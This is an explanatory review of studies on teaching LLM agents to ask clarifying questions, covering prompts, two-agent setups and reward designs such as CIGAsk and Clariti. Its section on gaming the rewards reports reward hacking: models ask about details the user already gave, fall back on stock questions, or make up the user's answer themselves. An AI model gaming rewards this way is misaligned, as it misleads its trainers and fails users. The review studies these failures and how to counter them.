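Chatbots learn much of their behavior from training in which people, or a model trained on people's choices, compare possible replies and the preferred kind is made more likely. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this process leads models to guess instead of asking. Raters normally judge only the next message, so a question looks unfinished beside a confident answer, and they never see the better answer that the question might have led to.

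They instead rated each opening message by its outcome. A program simulated the user's reply to each clarifying question and the model's next answer, then chose the opening message that led to the right answer for the most users. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. The test used 1,960 short factual questions, about 60% of them ambiguous, and three small models from the Llama and Gemma families.

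When the models always had to ask, those trained on outcomes scored 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9 out of 100. Those trained with an ordinary rating model, which judges one message at a time, scored 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5. In another experiment, the models could choose between asking and answering. Training on outcomes made Llama 2 ask in 56% of cases, up from 12%, and raised its score from 21.3 to 24.3. But its choices matched human judgments of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

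This is good evidence that rating outcomes produces more useful questions. It is weaker evidence about why models guess, because Zhang, Knox and Choi did not use single-message ratings to train a model that could choose whether to ask. Their raters were also programs, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer presumptuous answers over clarifying questions.

Rewarding only the final answer may also discourage questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained one model this way, with a simulated user available to reply. It asked about only 8.7% of ambiguous requests. But the starting model never asked questions in tests, so it had few to learn from. Rajput and Vogelstein started with a model that already asked 0.86 questions per problem. After training with a reward for working code and a question limit that rarely applied, two versions asked 0.86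 and 1.07 questions per problem. Rewarding the final result may therefore preserve a habit of asking but fail to create one.

In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) blame an earlier stage of training, in which models learn to predict the next word and so become good at filling blanks with plausible values. They may be right, but their experiments don't test this explanation because they changed the prompt, not the training.

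Benchmarks could add to the problem. If nobody is available to answer questions during a test, an agent that stops to ask scores zero, while one that guesses sometimes succeeds, especially under pass@3. A developer who picks models by such scores will tend to pick models that guess well. None of these studies tested whether that has happened.

### Telling agents to ask

Several coding products already let agents ask the user questions. According to Elfeki and colleagues, Claude Code has a tool for this, and Codex and Cursor have interactive modes, but agents rarely use them at the right time. Codex also has a plan mode, in which the agent studies the project and proposes a plan before writing any code. Users can add standing instructions in a file called AGENTS.md.

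*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a guide for Codex users, suggests an instruction for that file. The instruction forbids guessing when the code and documentation don't settle a question, and includes a warning that guesses fail 91% of the time on ambiguous tasks. That figure comes from ClarEval, a set of short programming problems that researchers deliberately made ambiguous. In an experiment on real software repairs that the guide also describes, an agent that couldn't ask still solved 54.8% of incomplete tasks, so an agent that relied on the 91% figure would probably ask too much.

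Wang, Shi and colleagues developed a more methodical prompt called Ask-when-Needed. Before each tool call, the model has to compare the user's request with the tool's description to check that it has every detail the tool requires. If a detail is missing or looks wrong, the model asks the user about it and waits for the answer before calling the tool. If none of the tools can do the job, the model tells the user so.

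To see how user requests go wrong in practice, researchers asked ten volunteers to write a request for each of 100 tools, based on the tools' descriptions. Of the faulty requests, 56.0% left out a key detail, such as the time for an alarm. Another 17.3% contained an error, 15.3% were beyond what the tools could do, and 11.3% could refer to more than one thing. The researchers then built a benchmark, Noisy ToolBench, by adding the same kinds of fault to 200 sound requests. They scored whether the model asked the expected question, called the right tools and completed the request, and counted unnecessary questions. In tests with eight models, Ask-when-Needed did better than existing ways of prompting agents to use tools.

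Every request in Noisy ToolBench has a fault, so the results don't show how often the prompt would make a model ask questions about a request that has no fault. The method, like Agarwal and colleagues' planner, also detects a missing detail only if someone has listed it as required.

### A second agent that looks for gaps

An agent busy repairing software may not consider what it hasn't been told. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, therefore split the work between two agents. One explores the project and edits the code. The other reads the first agent's record and looks for signs that the request is missing information. They tested this on incomplete versions of the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the share of bugs fixed, as reported in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*.

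| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete report, no questions | 54.8% | not given |
| Incomplete report, one agent that can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Incomplete report, two agents | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Full report | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With Claude, a single agent that could ask clarifying questions recovered 6.4 of the 15.6 points lost to missing information. The pair of agents recovered 14.6 points without retraining.

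The pair using Claude asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks, averaging three on each. On the tasks where it asked nothing, it fixed 76.9% of the bugs, and the agent that couldn't ask fixed 77.6% of the same bugs, so questions would have added little there. From these figures, the agent that couldn't ask must have fixed about 44% of the remaining bugs, while the pair fixed 66%. So the pair mostly asked where it needed to. Kimi reached the same overall result but asked more, with questions on 87% of tasks and an average of 8.7 questions per task.

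The pair also asked its questions earlier in a task. It asked 42% of them in the early stages and 43% in the middle, while Claude working alone asked 44% of its questions in the late stages.

Separating the two jobs seems a sensible explanation for the gain, but some of it may come from the second agent's extra review of the task, which also adds model calls.

### Training under a question budget

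Rajput and Vogelstein retrained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, to make the best use of a limited number of questions, whereas prompts and second agents leave the model unchanged. They used HumanEvalComm, a set of short Python problems whose descriptions researchers have made ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. At each turn, the model either asks a question or submits code. A simulated user with the full description answers the questions, and hidden tests check the code.

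The aim of the training is to

maximize the average share of tests passed, while keeping average questions per problem ≤ *d*

where *d* is the budget. The usual way to discourage questions is to subtract a fixed penalty for each one, but then someone has to try many penalties to find the one that produces, say, 0.75 questions per problem. Here the program adjusts the penalty itself. It works in rounds:

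1. The model attempts 32 problems, and the program records the test results and the number of questions, *q*, that it asked on average.
2. The program changes the penalty, λ, by 0.1 × (*q* − *d*). The penalty can't fall below zero or rise above 10.
3. The program scores the model's behavior by how much better the code did than expected, minus λ times how far the number of questions exceeded expectations.
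4. Training makes the behavior with high scores more likely, and the next round begins.

Suppose the budget is 0.75 questions per problem. If the model asks 40 questions in 32 problems, an average of 1.25, the penalty λ rises by 0.05. If it later asks 16 questions in 32 problems, an average of 0.5, λ falls by 0.025. Over 80 rounds, λ should settle at a level where the model roughly keeps to its budget.

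This penalty plays the same role as the burden of asking in the value-of-information rule, except that the developer chooses the number of questions and the program finds the matching penalty. The penalty doesn't measure how many points of accuracy a question is worth, because the program puts test results and question counts on a common scale before combining them.

The table shows the results on 417 problems that the model hadn't seen in training. Rajput and Vogelstein trained two versions at each of these budgets.

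| Budget | Questions per problem | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | about 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.72 and 0.78 | 74.8% and 76.1% |
| 1 | 1.07 and 0.86 | 76.4% and 77.8% |

With a budget of 0.75, both versions asked fewer questions than the untrained model, and their test pass rates were 5.8 and 7.1 points higher. With a budget of 0.5, the model asked about half as many questions as before, with no clear change in accuracy. Budgets above 1 brought no further gain.

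Training with a budget of 0 or 0.25 made the model less accurate. The loss of questions may not explain the drop, because neither version kept to its budget. The one with a budget of 0.25 asked 0.42 questions per problem in the final test, almost as many as the more accurate versions with a budget of 0.5. Strong pressure not to ask may have damaged the model's answers in some other way, or the training may have gone badly, since there was only one run at each of these budgets.

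Better questions explain part of the improvement at the higher budgets. For example, one problem description broke off after the words "the sum of squared". The untrained model asked what to do with an empty list, while a trained version asked what the task was and then solved it.

But the model also became better at writing code. With a budget of 1, it scored 81.1% on problems where it asked nothing, compared with 73.7% for the untrained model. On problems where it asked one question, it scored 77.4%, compared with 67.8%. These comparisons are rough because the two models didn't ask about the same problems, but a gain of more than seven points without any questions is hard to attribute to better asking. In another example, the untrained model asked whether "high" meant the height of a triangle, learned that it did, and then submitted a formula without the function around it. The trained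 model wrote the whole function without asking.

Rajput and Vogelstein acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. A useful control would be to train the same model to write code from the same incomplete descriptions with no chance to ask. The results come from one small model and one benchmark. Two versions trained with the same budget of 0.5 differed by 3.6 points. Every problem in the benchmark had a damaged description, so the model had no practice with complete ones.

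### Credit for a single question

A reward at the end of a task doesn't show which question helped. If the delivery agent asks about the van, the weather and the driver's hours and then plans a good route, ordinary training reinforces all three questions. Li, Wu and Meng designed CIGAsk to score each question separately. Their reward for a question is

0.3 × (log-probability of the correct answer with the user's reply − log-probability without it)

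A separate copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, supplies both probabilities. If the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60%, the natural logarithm of that probability rises by 1.1 and the reward is 0.33. If the reply doesn't change the probability, the reward is zero. Deng and colleagues train their clarifier on a similar difference, but they measure how much more predictable the user's goal becomes.

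This reward can only score questions the model asks, so CIGAsk adds a bonus for asking at the right time. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly brings no bonus or penalty.

The main tests used PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. In one example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. The table below shows the results when Li, Wu and Meng removed each part of the reward used to train a 7B model. The answer score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the model's words match the correct answer.

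| Rewards besides the final answer | Answer score | Score after asking | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Question reward only | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Timing bonus only | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 68.3 | 65.7 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The timing bonus did the most to make the model ask questions, and the question reward made those questions more useful. The improvement in usefulness was much larger in a 3B model. Without the question reward, that model learned to ask roughly as often, but its score after asking fell almost to zero.

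The full system still asked many needless questions. In 100 typical PACIFIC requests, of which only 16 are ambiguous, the model would ask a question on about 14 of the ambiguous ones and about 22 of the 84 clear ones, so most of its questions would go to users who had already been clear. With the same training, Gemma-2-9B asked fewer needless questions. It asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, though its answer score was slightly lower, at 77.4.

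The bonus also requires someone to label each training request as ambiguous or clear. That is feasible for questions about a table but would be much harder for a dispatcher's requests, which may look complete to anyone who doesn't know about the dentist's appointment.

### Questions that users can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained an 8B model, Clariti, to question users about bug reports before another agent starts work. To find out which information matters, they first removed different kinds of detail from bug reports and ran an agent on 700 of the altered reports. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. A statistical analysis linked success most strongly to information about the error, such as the message a program displays when it crashes, followed by details of how to fix the bug.

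The ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap. The paper is also inconsistent about how often each kind of detail is missing from vague reports. Its table gives 65% for error information and 33% for expected behavior, but the text swaps the two figures. The discrepancy affects the researchers' argument that models need training to stop asking about whatever is missing most often. If the table is right, error information is both the most often missing and the most useful.

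They also studied which questions users could answer. They counted a question as answerable if the full bug report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see or copy, such as an error message or a version number. Unanswerable ones were often about the inner workings of the software, which the person reporting the bug may never have looked at.

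As the lists of questions grew longer, the agent's success rate leveled off and the share of answerable questions fell. Harder reports may have prompted the longer lists, so this doesn't prove that the extra questions were useless, but it gives little reason to ask them.

Clariti's training rewards questions that the user can answer and hasn't already answered, that aren't generic or repetitive, and that concern the kinds of information linked to success. The table shows results on 250 shortened bug reports, with the same agent doing all the repairs.

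| Source of the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| Clariti | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| Clariti without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
| Clariti without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% |
| Full report, no questions | 41.6% | 0 | – |

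Clariti matched GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions and recovered three-quarters of the success lost to the missing details. It asked about errors in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. But nearly two-thirds of Clariti's questions had no answer in the full report.

The table doesn't fit well with the researchers' conclusion that unanswerable questions actively harm the agent. They base it on the finding that removing the answerability reward nearly wiped out the gain. But without that reward, the share of answerable questions fell by only about three percentage points, and the agent still did slightly better than with no questions. The two reduced versions of Clariti asked about the same number of answerable questions per report, roughly 0.85, yet the agent fixed 24.4% of the bugs with one and 32.0% with the other. Either chance played a large part or the questions differed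 in a way the scores don't measure.

### How models can game the rewards

A model can raise its reward without becoming more helpful. If it is rewarded for asking answerable questions, the easiest approach is to ask about something the user has already said. For example, when a user reports that a build fails with exit code 1, the model can ask which exit code the build returns. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig therefore check first whether the questions repeat what the user has said, and a set that fails gets no credit for its other qualities. They found that a model could also settle on a few stock questions that suit almost any bug report, such as which version the user has. Comparing questions across reports lets the training penalize these too.

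CIGAsk's timing bonus has a similar weakness, because any question about an ambiguous request earns it, even a useless one. This can lead to models like the 3B one, which kept asking without getting better answers. The question reward corrects for this weakness, but only because the scoring copy of the model stays fixed. When the model in training scored its own questions, its answer score fell from 79.5 to 60.7 and it asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests. Li, Wu and Meng attribute this to a score that shifts as the model changes.

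CIGAsk's models sometimes wrote a question but supplied a plausible answer themselves instead of asking the user, or only restated the request. Removing the timing bonus roughly doubled the rate of failed questions.

If the simulated user reveals the final answer, the model can also be rewarded for a poor question. Zhang, Knox and Choi discarded replies that contained the answer. In CIGAsk, the simulated user is not allowed to mention any figures from the table, gives one detail at a time, and asks the model to be specific if a question is vague. These rules prevent unearned rewards, but they also train the model for an unusually disciplined user.

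### Whether the gains carry over

The evidence on transfer is limited but fairly encouraging. Clariti was trained on bug reports from different software projects than the ones in its test, and a different model prepared the training examples. Its gains therefore don't come from memorizing particular projects. But both sets consist of bug reports, and learning to ask for error messages wouldn't help an agent that works as a dispatcher. In HiL-Bench, training on database tasks also improved questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

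CIGAsk also worked on conversations about written passages and on general factual questions, but Li, Wu and Meng retrained the model for each. Without retraining, the model trained on financial tables asked clarifying questions in response to only 5.6% and 9.4% of the requests in two sets of general-knowledge questions. When it had to answer directly, its accuracy was about the same as before training. These results suggest that the training didn't make the model ask indiscriminately, but they don't show that it could find the right question in a new field.

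The quality of the user's answers during training also matters. CIGAsk did nearly as well with a 7B model playing the user as with GPT-4o. With a 3B model in that role, the answer score fell from 79.5 to 67.7, and the system asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous requests. In a check of eight conversations, the 3B model replied in line with the user's intention only once. It might say that a question concerned the 2019 fiscal year when the user meant the change between two quarters. After a wrong reply like this, a good question earns little or no reward. Developers who train agents on real conversations would face the same problem when busy users answer carelessly.
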